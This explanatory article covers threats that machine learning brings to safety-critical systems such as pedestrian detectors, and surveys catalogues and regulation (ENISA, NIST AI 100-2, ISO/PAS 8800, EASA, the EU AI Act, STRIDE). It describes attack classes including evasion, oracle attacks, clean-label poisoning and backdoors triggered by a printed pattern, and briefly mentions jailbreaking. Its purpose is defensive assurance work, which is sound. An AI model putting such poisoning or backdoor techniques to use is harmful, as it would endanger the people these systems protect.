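# Threats that machine learning brings to safety-critical systems, and the properties they require

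## How machine learning changes safety-critical development

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can harm its users, the public or the environment. Examples include flight controls, train brakes, radiation therapy machines and the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. For decades, engineers have built the software in such systems by writing down rules, and regulators have accepted it on evidence that the rules are right and that the program follows them. With machine learning (ML), a computer derives the rules from examples instead. This lets a car recognise pedestrians or a train detect an obstacle on the track, tasks for which nobody knows how to write adequate rules by hand. It also exposes the system to threats that the older standards were not written with in mind, including wrong or tampered training data, inputs crafted to mislead the system, and conditions that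 the examples did not cover.

### Hazards, criticality and traceability

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the conventional process for developing safety-critical systems. Engineers first identify hazards, then judge how likely and how severe each resulting harm would be, and choose safeguards against it. Next they write safety requirements and build the system to meet them. They then check whether the product meets its requirements (verification) and whether it is the right product for its safety purpose (validation), and they keep monitoring the system once it is in service. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates, which need not be zero.

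How much evidence a function needs depends on what happens if it fails. In civil aviation, engineers list the aircraft's functions and grade the loss of each one on a scale from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The grade helps determine a development assurance level, from E for the least critical functions to A for the most. Other industries use safety integrity levels, usually numbered 1 to 4; the National Academies place traffic lights at the bottom of that scale and fly-by-wire flight controls at the top. A higher level requires more redundancy, more testing and stricter design rules. It is hard to count the mistakes left in a program, so the standards instead prescribe more discipline where a mistake would do more harm, on the assumption that disciplined developers leave fewer behind.

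Much of that discipline consists of traceability, which *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) defines as the ability to follow a requirement through its life both forwards and backwards. For example, a car may be required to brake if it will reach an obstacle in less than 1.5 seconds. An assessor tracing forwards from this requirement finds the few lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 seconds. Tracing backwards, the assessor picks any line of code and finds the requirement that justifies it. If there is none, either somebody forgot to write the requirement or the program does something nobody asked for. Traceability is compulsory for automotive, medical and aerospace software, as *ReqToCode* (2026) points out, but in practice the records sit in spreadsheets and separate tools and fall out of date as the code changes.

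### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, the kind that matters most here, developers collect inputs and attach to each one the answer they want, called the label. For a vision system the input might be a photograph and the label "pedestrian". The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, and a large vision network has millions or billions of them. A loss function L measures how far the model's answer lies from the label. Training means changing the parameters, step by step, so that the average loss over the N examples goes down:

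R̂(f) = (1/N) · Σ L(f(Xᵢ), Yᵢ)

Statisticians call this quantity the empirical risk of the model f on inputs Xᵢ with labels Yᵢ. A safety engineer would like to know the true risk, R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)], which is the average loss over all the inputs the model will receive in use. Nobody can compute it, because the full distribution of future inputs is unknown.

Developers therefore estimate it, and for that they usually divide their examples into three sets. They fit the parameters on the training data. They use the validation data to choose between candidate models and settings. The test data stay out of reach until the end, and the score on them serves as the estimate of performance in use. If developers keep adjusting the model until the test score looks good, the estimate loses its worth. It also holds only as far as the test data resemble the conditions of use. (Validation data, confusingly,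 have little to do with validation in the safety engineer's sense.)

In offline learning, a model's parameters are frozen before deployment, so test results still apply to the function that runs in the car. With online learning, the model keeps updating on operational data, and each update produces a slightly different function that nobody has tested. Even a frozen model may need to be replaced by later versions. The National Academies argue that systems in open environments, where new kinds of vehicle or object keep appearing, need a loop in which operators detect the novelty, collect data on it and retrain.

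### A pedestrian detector and its requirements

Suppose a carmaker wants its cars to brake for people, and requires an ML detector to report every pedestrian in the vehicle's path. "Pedestrian" is hard to define. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) tried a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which excludes anyone in a wheelchair. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" leads to "human", which doesn't help when the input is a grid of pixels. Any definition outside mathematics has this weakness, as they concede, but it is most serious in the tasks for which people want ML, where the concept in the requirement is far removed from the data the machine receives.

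Developers close the gap with examples, such as thousands of street scenes in which annotators have drawn a box around each person. The boxes determine what counts as a pedestrian in cases that nobody described in writing, such as a child half hidden by a parked van. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset must count as part of the specification. The National Academies go further and treat the training examples as the specification of the learned component, which will always be incomplete because no one can photograph every possible scene. If no picture contains a wheelchair, the specification does not cover wheelchair users, and a reviewer who reads only the written requirement will not find the omission.

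An assessor who traces a requirement forwards arrives at code that multiplies pixel values by weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. Almost any image exercises all of this code, whether or not it contains a person. As Delseny and colleagues observe, the usual measures of test coverage, such as whether every instruction and branch has run, therefore provide little information about learned behaviour. Tracing backwards is harder still, because no requirement justifies an individual weight, such as a value of 0.0317 in the twelfth layer. The training algorithm set that number jointly with millions of others because the combination lowered the average loss.

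Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, describe the change as a move from deduction to induction. Programmers used to write the rules, but now an algorithm infers them from data, so a specification also has to cover the data and the learning process. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the same change for DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and adds that neural networks break the standard's tests because their output is not deterministic. The claim about determinism seems overstated, because a frozen network will normally give the same answer to the same image, and most of the randomness lies in the training. Engineers can repeat a test, but a pass on one image is little evidence that the network will pass on the next, even if only the lighting differs.

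Some traceability also remains. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), the developers separate the code that performs the network's arithmetic from the learned numbers. They generate the code from a design model with a qualified tool, and handle the numbers as a "parameter data item", an existing DO-178C category for data loaded alongside a program. An assessor can check that the right numbers reached the aircraft and that the arithmetic is correct. Showing that those numbers make a good estimator requires separate evidence about the data and the training.

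### Faults, errors, failures and threats

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard terms for the stages by which such a component goes wrong. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, as far as anyone can establish it.

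In the pedestrian detector, the fault might be a batch of training images in which annotators left out the boxes around people in wheelchairs. The fault can lie dormant for years, until a wheelchair user crosses the road and the network computes a low score for that region of the image. The error is that the car's internal list of objects then omits this person. Unless something corrects the list, such as a radar that detects the person, the car fails to brake, which is the failure. The chain also crosses the boundaries between components, because the failure of one acts as a fault on the next. For example, the detector's wrong output is a faulty input to the braking controller.

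A system can also fail while meeting its specification. Avižienis and colleagues define failure in terms of the function a system is supposed to perform, so a detector built correctly to a specification that omits wheelchairs still fails, and the fault lies in the specification. People may recognise this fault only after an accident.

The same work uses "threats" as the collective name for faults, errors and failures, whether they stem from wear, a slip, a bad decision or malice. Security specialists use the word more narrowly. The glossary entry for *threat* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mostly describes circumstances or events that could do damage through unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. The distinction is not quite clear-cut, since NIST's entry for *threat source* includes situations that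 trigger a weakness by accident.

For safety work, it is more useful to define a threat broadly, as anything, accidental or deliberate, that could make a system lose a property its safety depends on. A pedestrian on a crossing comes to the same harm whether a tired annotator skips a bounding box or a saboteur deletes it. The cause still matters for defences, because careless mistakes are scattered, while an attacker looks for the place where a mistake will do the most damage.

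### Three errors built into learning

A system can miss a pedestrian even if nobody made a mistake. Delseny and colleagues list three sources of inaccuracy inherent in learning. Here they use "error" in the statistical sense of a distance between functions, not to mean the wrong internal state described above.

Approximation error is the distance between the true relation of images to pedestrians, which nobody knows, and the closest function that the chosen type of model can represent. A small network may lack the capacity to tell a distant person from a signpost. Estimation error arises because the training set is only a sample, so the function that fits it best is rarely the one that works best on the road. Optimisation error arises when the training algorithm does not find the function that fits the sample best. For instance, it may settle in a local minimum, where every small change to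 the weights increases the error on the sample although a better setting exists elsewhere.

Write R* for the lowest risk that any predictor could reach, h* for the best function of the chosen type, ĥ for the best one given the training data, and h′ for the one that training actually delivers. The excess risk then splits into three terms, in the same order:

R(h′) − R* = [R(h*) − R*] + [R(ĥ) − R(h*)] + [R(h′) − R(ĥ)]

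R* is seldom zero, since fog or distance can make an image ambiguous for any observer. A richer type of model reduces the first term but tends to increase the second, which only more or better data will bring down. Theoretical limits exist on how far performance in use can fall short of performance in training, but the classical ones are of no practical use for large networks. Delseny and colleagues calculate that keeping this gap to about 10⁻⁵ would take at least around 10¹⁵ examples for a model with a VC dimension (a measure of complexity) of 10⁵. Tighter limits exist for some special cases.

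Some wrong outputs are normal for an ML component, so when discussing its development, Delseny and colleagues use "fault" only for a human action or choice that could affect the safety of the system. For example, choosing a network that is too small is a fault, but the approximation error it increases is not.

### The DEEL white paper and its eight properties

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* is a white paper by a workgroup within DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a French-Canadian research programme. The group met under a research institute in Toulouse, and its members came from companies such as Airbus, Thales, Safran, Renault and the French railway operator SNCF. They found that the standards then in force had no objectives for collecting data, labelling them or training a model (regulators and standards bodies have since begun to fill the gap). So they asked, "What properties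 should a ML-based system possess to be certified?" They listed eight, which they call high-level properties. The right-hand column applies each one to the pedestrian detector.

| Property | Definition | In a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability | How far an independent party can examine development and verification | An outsider can see who labelled which images, and how |
| Data quality | How far the data are free of defects and have the desired features | The boxes are correct, and wheelchairs appear |
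| Explainability | How far people can come to understand the model's behaviour | Engineers can find out which part of an image led to a detection |
| Maintainability | Ability to extend or improve the system while it still meets its unchanged requirements | Retraining for e-scooters does not spoil the detection of children |
| Resilience | Ability to go on operating after a fault or an error has occurred | Radar covers for a missed detection |
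| Robustness | Ability to perform the intended function on abnormal or unknown inputs; also, equivalent responses to similar inputs | Detection holds up in heavy rain, and a few altered pixels do not change it |
| Specifiability | How far a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely | The requirements settle who counts as a pedestrian |
| Verifiability | Ability to evaluate an implementation and determine whether it meets its requirements | Tests can show whether the detector meets its stated miss rate |

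The workgroup considered the eight properties necessary as a set, but not sufficient. Most are matters of degree, and their definitions contain no thresholds, so nobody can yet use them to pass or fail a product.

The group first meant to go through the development process step by step, find the points where a designer could introduce a fault, and trace each fault to its effect on the safety of the finished system. Its own example is the choice of starting values for the weights, where setting them all to zero is a well-known mistake. Tracing the effects of such choices proved "intractable in practice" because training is so complex and opaque. No one can say how many more people a car would hit if its designers had picked a different optimisation method, but designers can train the detector with each method and measure which version copes better with rain. The group therefore studied how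 designers' choices affect the intermediate properties instead of final safety. With this approach, somebody still has to show how much robustness or data quality safety requires for the particular vehicle and its roads.

The white paper leaves out several topics that matter for a list of threats. It covers only offline supervised learning, which excludes both models that keep learning in service and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It covers maintenance only briefly, and does not examine in detail the faults that arise when engineers convert a model to run on its final hardware. It also omits cybersecurity, although it discusses inputs crafted to deceive a model under robustness and resilience. Tambon and colleagues, whose review of 217 papers grew out of the same programme, also set security aside, on the ground that it is a major issue in all systems.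 That is a fair reason to omit threats such as stolen passwords, but a poor reason to omit poisoned training data, an attack that works only because the system learns.

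## Published threat catalogues and what regulators ask for

Several published catalogues can serve as a starting point for listing the threats to an ML component, but each serves one professional community. None covers everything that could make a pedestrian detector miss someone. For example, the DEEL workgroup set cybersecurity aside, and most security catalogues leave out accidents.

### Lists of attacks

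European aviation guidance draws its threats from ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021). ENISA is the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Its editors reviewed more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security, and consulted an expert group. They arrived at six threats, with seven sub-threats beneath them:

- Evasion: an attacker finds small changes to an input that cause a large change in the output. In ENISA's example, images projected onto a house make an autonomous car brake suddenly.
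- Oracle attack: an attacker sends the model a series of crafted inputs and studies the outputs, to learn about the model or its training data.
- Poisoning: an attacker alters the data or the model to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Disclosure: training data or the model's parameters leak.
- Compromise of components: an attacker tampers with something the developers rely on, such as an open-source library.
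- Failure or malfunction: the application stops working, for instance after a human mistake or because someone has built an input that takes extremely long to process.

ENISA places each threat in a life cycle of ten stages, from data collection to monitoring. Evasion appears only at the last stage, because it needs a model in use. Poisoning appears at eight of the ten stages, all except testing and evaluation. Safety engineers should probably consider poisoning at those two stages as well, since anyone who tampers with the test data can make a bad model pass.

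ENISA also names the weaknesses that allow each threat and offers a total of 37 security controls against those weaknesses. For example, using unreliable sources for labelling can allow altered labels. Listing weaknesses is useful to a development team, which is likely to know who labels its images even if it doesn't know who might attack it. ENISA warns that nobody has validated the ML-specific controls in depth.

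*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST as AI 100-2, classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Someone attacking a predictive system, such as a pedestrian detector, may want to make it unavailable, make it give wrong outputs, or extract confidential information from it. The attacker may be able to control the training data, model parameters, source code or the inputs the model receives in use. The weakest capability is query access, which only lets the attacker submit inputs and see the outputs.

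Sorting attacks by the capabilities they require helps a reviewer judge whether an attack is plausible. An attacker normally needs to control some of the training images to plant a backdoor, and some of what later appears in front of the camera to trigger it. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other attack that requires both kinds of control. The second kind is easy to get on a public road, where a printed pattern on a jacket might be enough. The defence therefore depends mostly on who has access to the training data.

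The threat also depends on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing. Few real attackers have complete knowledge, but researchers study the white-box case because it shows how the system performs against a worst-case attacker.

The NIST taxonomy is more detailed where the two lists overlap. ENISA has one entry for poisoning, with altered labels as its only sub-threat. NIST separates several forms, including clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds misleading examples without controlling their labels. A team that checks only for altered labels could find every label correct and still train on poisoned data.

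Even the finer list is incomplete, because Vassilev and colleagues do not try to cover all the literature on such attacks, which grew by more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for their report has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index of attacks begins, so anyone copying entries from the index should look up the correction.

Both lists exclude failures caused by a model's inaccuracy, which every carmaker has to expect. ENISA's entry for malfunction leaves out algorithms that are "not accurate enough to handle all real-life situations". Vassilev and colleagues likewise put inaccuracy, and other flaws that do harm without an attacker, out of scope. Neither list therefore covers a detector that misses wheelchair users because its training data had no photographs of them. ENISA does include human error, such as using an application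 for a purpose that its developers didn't foresee, but this is a small part of its list.

### Lists of insufficiencies

German researchers working on automated cars and trains start from the weaknesses of the learned component itself, which they call AI safety concerns. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, 2024) describes these as insufficiencies specific to AI. Schnitzer uses them to build an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Developers work through the concerns and produce evidence that each one is absent. Schnitzer applies the method to a driverless regional train.

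The method ties each piece of evidence to a named weakness, so an assessor can see what each test is for. But the argument also depends on the list being complete. If a concern isn't listed, nobody looks for evidence about it, and the gap isn't visible in the finished argument. "Absent" also has to be read loosely, because developers can often only show that a weakness adds no more risk than the system can tolerate.

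The nearest equivalent among published standards is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known by its number, ISO/PAS 8800. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued it as a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. It addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour with three kinds of cause:

- Output insufficiencies, where the component runs as built but its answer is not good enough, such as a low score for a pedestrian in fog.
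- Systematic errors, which people introduce during development and which recur whenever the same conditions do.
- Random hardware errors, such as a bit that flips in the memory holding the weights.

ISO's final draft contains a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root causes, and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. This structure resembles the sequence of fault, error and failure that Avižienis and colleagues defined. Unlike ENISA's list of attacks, it helps an engineer trace how a missing bounding box leads to a car failing to brake. The draft also has a separate safety analysis for datasets.

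ISO/PAS 8800 does not govern the development of AI outside the vehicle, such as in a roadside camera that reports obstacles, although it does consider how such a camera could endanger the car. It has no specific guidance on software tools that use AI and does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. It also excludes systems designed for drivers with disabilities.

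### How little the lists overlap

The table compares the stated scopes of the two security lists with that of ISO/PAS 8800. Schnitzer's concerns would fall mainly within the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, because an insufficiency can arise without an attacker.

| Threat | ENISA | Vassilev and colleagues | ISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs altered to mislead the model | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Poisoned data or model | Yes | Yes | Not named |
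| Theft of the model or its data | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Inputs built to slow the model down | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Accidental defects in training data | Partly, as human error or bias | Excluded | Yes |
| Model too inaccurate for real conditions | Excluded | Excluded | Yes |
| Random hardware errors | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| Attacks on the surrounding IT infrastructure | Excluded | Excluded | Not named |

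Only accidental defects in the data appear on both sides, and ENISA covers them thinly. In practice the overlap is somewhat larger, because a poisoned dataset also produces bad outputs, and an engineer who looks for their causes might find the poisoning. But someone who expects carelessness will check a random sample of labels, and that sample has a good chance of missing a few dozen well-chosen images that a saboteur has altered.

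A company that divides the security and safety lists between its security and safety departments can complete both and still miss a threat. Suppose an outside firm labels the street scenes. The security staff check that nobody can break into the firm's servers, and the safety staff check that the labels are accurate on average. Both may fail to check whether one annotator could mislabel every person in a particular kind of clothing unnoticed. For most projects, a sensible starting point is one list of each kind, plus a conventional IT security standard to cover attacks on servers and networks.

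### EASA's three security objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, asks applicants to draw up their own list. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning contains three objectives on information security:

- IS-01: for each AI-based system or subsystem and its datasets, the applicant identifies the information security risks that affect safety, including the specific threats that ML introduces.
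- IS-02: the applicant documents how it will mitigate those risks.
- IS-03: the applicant validates and verifies that the security controls reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

One of EASA's use cases is a camera system that guides an aircraft to the runway. Under IS-01, the system's developer might identify the risk that someone tampers with runway images bought from a supplier. Under IS-02, the developer might document a plan to check where each image came from and screen the set for anomalies. IS-03 would require evidence that these checks work, for instance from a trial in which testers plant altered images and count how many go undetected.

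To help applicants meet IS-01, EASA names three attacks they could consider: evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks, with definitions close to ENISA's. An oracle attack does not bring down an aircraft by itself, but EASA includes it because, besides exposing trade secrets, it reveals information about the model that helps the attacker design a more harmful attack. The three attacks are part of what EASA calls an "anticipated means of compliance", an expected way to satisfy an objective, so the list is neither compulsory nor complete.

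EASA also provides a figure that places high-level threats along the ML component's life cycle, following ENISA's definitions. EASA describes this set as "subject to change depending on application specificities and threats evolutions". An applicant who copied the figure into a submission would therefore not meet IS-01 and would still have to work out which threats apply to the particular system.

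EASA knows of no commonly recognised protection against attacks that has proved effective in all cases, and it expects that the initial protection of an ML application may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. It therefore wants systems that fail safely when an unforeseen attack succeeds. This seems sound, because if nobody can show that a defence will hold for the twenty or thirty years an airliner may fly, the rest of the aircraft has to tolerate that defence failing.

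The three objectives concern only security. A runway image mislabelled by accident comes under EASA's requirements for data management and learning assurance, and under its safety assessment, which relates the model's performance to the probability of failure. The Concept Paper covers both accidents and attacks, but in separate sections with a few cross-references.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

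Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, the broadest legal requirement in Europe, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Unlike most of the catalogues, it covers both accidents and attacks. Its fourth paragraph requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Its fifth paragraph addresses outsiders' attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

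These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* records that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force six days before that date. The amendment's official text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics and employment, have until 2 December 2027. Systems built into products under the safety laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I have until 2 August 2028.

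The Act applies only indirectly to cars, trains and aircraft, which are in Section B of that annex. The EU has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for each sector, so Article 15 will bind the maker of a pedestrian detector only as far as vehicle law adopts it. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery into Section B as well. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, and the requirements are intended to apply from 2 August 2028.

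### Aviation rules in preparation

Article 108 of the AI Act links the Act to aviation by amending the EU's basic aviation regulation (EASA, 2026). In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the Act's high-risk requirements. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers AI that assists people or works together with them, and deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to fit this generic framework to the rules of each aviation domain.

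The technical guidance is also changing. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Such a system has no pilot on board to notice when the runway detector is wrong, so its developers may need to take seriously some threats that a crewed aircraft could tolerate.

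Manufacturers are also waiting for an industry standard on how to develop ML for aircraft. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States are writing it jointly, as ED-324/ARP6983. They had not published it by early December 2026, and EUROCAE's working-group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists ED-324 as a draft. A separate report on the information security of AI in aviation is also a draft, and a report on what reinforcement learning would require beyond ED-324 is due in June 2027. Until the standard is published, applicants have no industry standard of this kind to cite and have to agree their approach with EASA.

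### European cybersecurity standards

The fifth paragraph of Article 15 lists threats but does not explain how to deal with them. A draft European standard, prEN 18282, is meant to fill that gap for high-risk systems. The draft is titled *Artificial intelligence* and comes from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. It takes a developer through the system's circumstances, its vulnerabilities, the relevant threats and the resulting risks, and then through measures, tests and documentation. For each of the five threats in Article 15, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. It also has clauses on acceptance criteria and on specific tests, such as tests of how well a model resists poisoning. IS-01 to IS-03 contain no acceptance criteria; for aircraft, EASA defines acceptable risk in the product's certification specifications.

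"Model flaws" is the entry closest to the safety lists. The draft defines a model flaw as a weakness in design, architecture, configuration or implementation that someone exploits, and adds that such flaws exist independently of any attack. A model's failure to detect wheelchairs could count if an attacker used it, but it would also harm people without an attacker. Because the draft covers only cybersecurity, a developer who followed only this draft could reasonably leave harm without an attacker to someone else.

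If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. That would make the standard's list of threats very influential, even though nobody would have to use it.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a shorter document from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), is already a full European standard, EN 304 223. It contains 13 baseline principles for the security of AI systems. One is that developers should evaluate the threats and manage the risks. The last covers disposing of data and models at the end of a system's life, which is not one of ENISA's ten stages. Disposal matters because an attacker could use a carelessly discarded model to gain white-box knowledge of a successor built from the same data.

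### Law, guidance and drafts

Few of these documents are binding today. The EU's binding rules on information security for aviation organisations, Regulations (EU) 2022/1645 and 2023/203, apply whether or not an organisation uses ML. Guidance can also become binding within a project. EASA, for example, does not regard Issue 02 as definitive but reserves the right to invoke it when certifying a particular product. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

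| Document | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law | In force, but not yet applicable to high-risk systems |
| Regulations (EU) 2022/1645 and 2023/203 | Law | In force; the first has applied since October 2025 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Published December 2025 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Published December 2024; already marked for revision |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Published March 2024 |
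| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST AI 100-2) | Voluntary reference | Published March 2025 |
| ENISA list | Voluntary reference | Published December 2021 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Published 10 November 2025 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Comments closed 12 August 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (EUROCAE and SAE) | Draft standard | Target date 31 December 2026 |
| prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC) | Draft standard | Sent out for comment May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |

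## Deriving the threat list for a particular system

The published catalogues describe ML components in general. To find the threats to one particular component, a team has to know what the component does, how people develop it and who can interfere with it. The work goes in this order:

1. Record the facts about the system, including every development activity.
2. Derive threats from those facts, preferably in more than one way.
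3. Merge the duplicates, and write up each remaining threat so that an outsider can check it.

### Facts to record first

The record begins with what the component reports, who or what acts on the output, and what happens if the output is wrong, late or missing. These facts determine the criticality level. It then gives the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system should work. For a pedestrian detector, these might be city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night but not in snow.

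Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes that the ODD cover not only roads and weather but also the people involved (labellers, users and the people whom the data describe), the routes by which something can reach the model, and the assets worth protecting. Developers have to consider every category, even one in which they see no risk. This takes longer, but it makes them identify the labellers, for example, before deciding that the labellers pose no threat.

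For the development activities, a convenient frame is the life cycle that Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, drew from the research literature and from more than 15 projects on robots and autonomous systems. It has four stages:

- Data management: collecting data, preprocessing them (which includes labelling), augmenting them with extra samples, and analysing what is still missing.
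- Model learning: choosing a type of model, setting the parameters of the training algorithm, training, and sometimes transfer learning, which reuses a model from a related task.
- Model verification: turning requirements into checks, testing on separate data, and sometimes proving mathematically that the model has a certain property.
- Model deployment: integrating the model into the system, monitoring it, and updating it through offline maintenance or online learning.

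Developers repeat this cycle several times, because a failed test sends them back to collect more data or retrain. The record should cover every round. If the detector fails on night scenes, for example, the extra night images may come from a different supplier and be labelled more hastily. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) divides the life cycle into 19 steps. The last, archiving and decommissioning, is worth adding to the four stages, because an attacker can learn from a discarded model.

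The table shows how the main facts change the list.

| Fact | Threats it adds | If it does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| The system works in an open environment | Unfamiliar objects, weather and behaviour | With a few bounded numerical inputs, mainly values outside the stated range |
| Outsiders can influence what the sensors pick up | Adversarial inputs | Only insiders or a compromised sensor could alter the inputs |
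| Outsiders can query the model | Oracle attacks | An attacker would need a stolen copy or a similar model |
| Outside suppliers provide data | Poisoned or unrepresentative data | Tampering by insiders remains |
| People label the data | Careless or deliberately wrong labels | Errors in whatever produces the labels remain |
| Developers reuse a pre-trained model | Backdoors and defects inherited from it | No inherited weights, but software libraries still need checking |
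| Training uses synthetic data | Simulation gap (differences between simulated and real inputs) | No simulation gap, but rare events may be missing |
| Developers retrain on field data | Poisoning at every update; loss of earlier abilities | The model stays as tested, but conditions may drift away from it |
| Developers convert the model for its final hardware | Changed outputs, for instance from lower numerical precision | No conversion faults |
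| A person acts on the output | Misreading, over-reliance, ignored warnings | Nobody is there to catch a wrong output |

Many facts about a system replace one threat with another instead of shortening the list. A team that uses no synthetic data avoids the threat of simulated pedestrians that don't look like real ones, but it may have no images of a child running out from behind a bus. The table omits criticality because it affects the evidence needed for each threat, not which threats exist.

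### Striking entries from a catalogue

The quickest way to derive threats is to go through a published catalogue and either keep each entry or strike it out with a written reason. Schnitzer does this for the driverless train. A catalogue brings in attacks that nobody on the team has heard of, and an assessor can easily see which entries the team considered.

The written reason should be a fact that an assessor can check, rather than just "unlikely". An example is "No outsider can query the model, because it runs on a sealed computer without a network connection", which stops being true if somebody adds remote diagnostics.

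Khlaaf objects that collections of every possible harm do not show how a harm applies to a particular system, how probable it is, or how to find it. The objection is fair. Striking entries from such a collection also cannot reveal a threat specific to the system, such as a labelling tool that loses boxes near the edge of the screen.

### Asking how each activity can fail

Developers can find such threats by taking each activity in turn and asking how it or its outputs could go wrong. Delseny and colleagues did this for designers' choices, from the specification and datasets to the software framework. For each possible fault, they wanted a way to prevent it, detect and remove it, or limit its effects in the finished system.

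In their example, all the starting weights are zero. Training corrects each weight according to its share in the error. If every weight is zero, the units between input and output in a typical network pass nothing on, so their weights have no share in the error and never change. The network then gives the same answer for every image. Developers would notice this fault almost at once, but they could easily miss a data augmentation script that shifts each image ten pixels to the left without moving the boxes around the people.

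*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) applies the same idea to security. It builds on STRIDE, a Microsoft method named after six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Each threat violates one security property. Tampering, for example, violates integrity, and denial of service violates availability. *STRIDE-AI* adapts these properties to ML, so that a model counts as available only if its outputs are useful and clearly distinguishable from random noise. It then lists the assets that each stage of the life cycle produces, how each asset can fail, and which properties and threats each failure involves. The table gives four of the paper's seven data assets.

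| Asset | How it can fail | Properties | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The sample does not represent the domain | Authenticity, confidentiality, availability, authorisation | Spoofing, disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege |
| Labelled data | Someone deletes items, adds false ones or changes labels | Authenticity, integrity | Spoofing, tampering |
| Validation data | A changed item makes training stop too early | Integrity, availability | Tampering, denial of service |
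| Held-out test cases | Accuracy on them does not match the application's goals | Integrity, confidentiality, availability | Tampering, disclosure, denial of service |

In the general table, the raw data row omits integrity, and therefore tampering, although the attacks that Mauri and Damiani describe for raw data include stealthy modification. Their case study does assign integrity to raw data, but a team that copied the general table would miss the most obvious attack on its raw data. The mapping also fits accidents badly. An unrepresentative sample usually comes from carelessness or a lack of money, but STRIDE requires it to be listed as an attack, such as a company publishing biased data to damage its competitors' models. For safety work, the column of failure modes is therefore more useful than the threats column.

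The case study concerns a solar power company that predicts equipment failures from sensor readings. An attacker could tamper with the training data by injecting false readings or by changing the labels on real ones. Devices at the power stations sign the readings cryptographically, so Mauri and Damiani strike out the first possibility. They keep the second, because the company adds the labels after the devices have signed the data. The example shows why a team has to record the order of the activities and not just their names. (A signature also does nothing about a faulty sensor, whose wrong readings arrive correctly signed.)

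A different framework, also called *STRIDE-AI* (2026), covers generative AI. It treats jailbreaking, in which a user gets around a model's restrictions through prompts, as elevation of privilege. That mapping is of little use for a pedestrian detector. *SecMLOps* (2026) applies STRIDE to a pedestrian detector in sessions where a security engineer works with the system's architect and a data scientist. This mix makes sense because the security engineer may not know that training stops early when the validation error rises, and the data scientist may not see that an attacker could exploit this to sabotage training.

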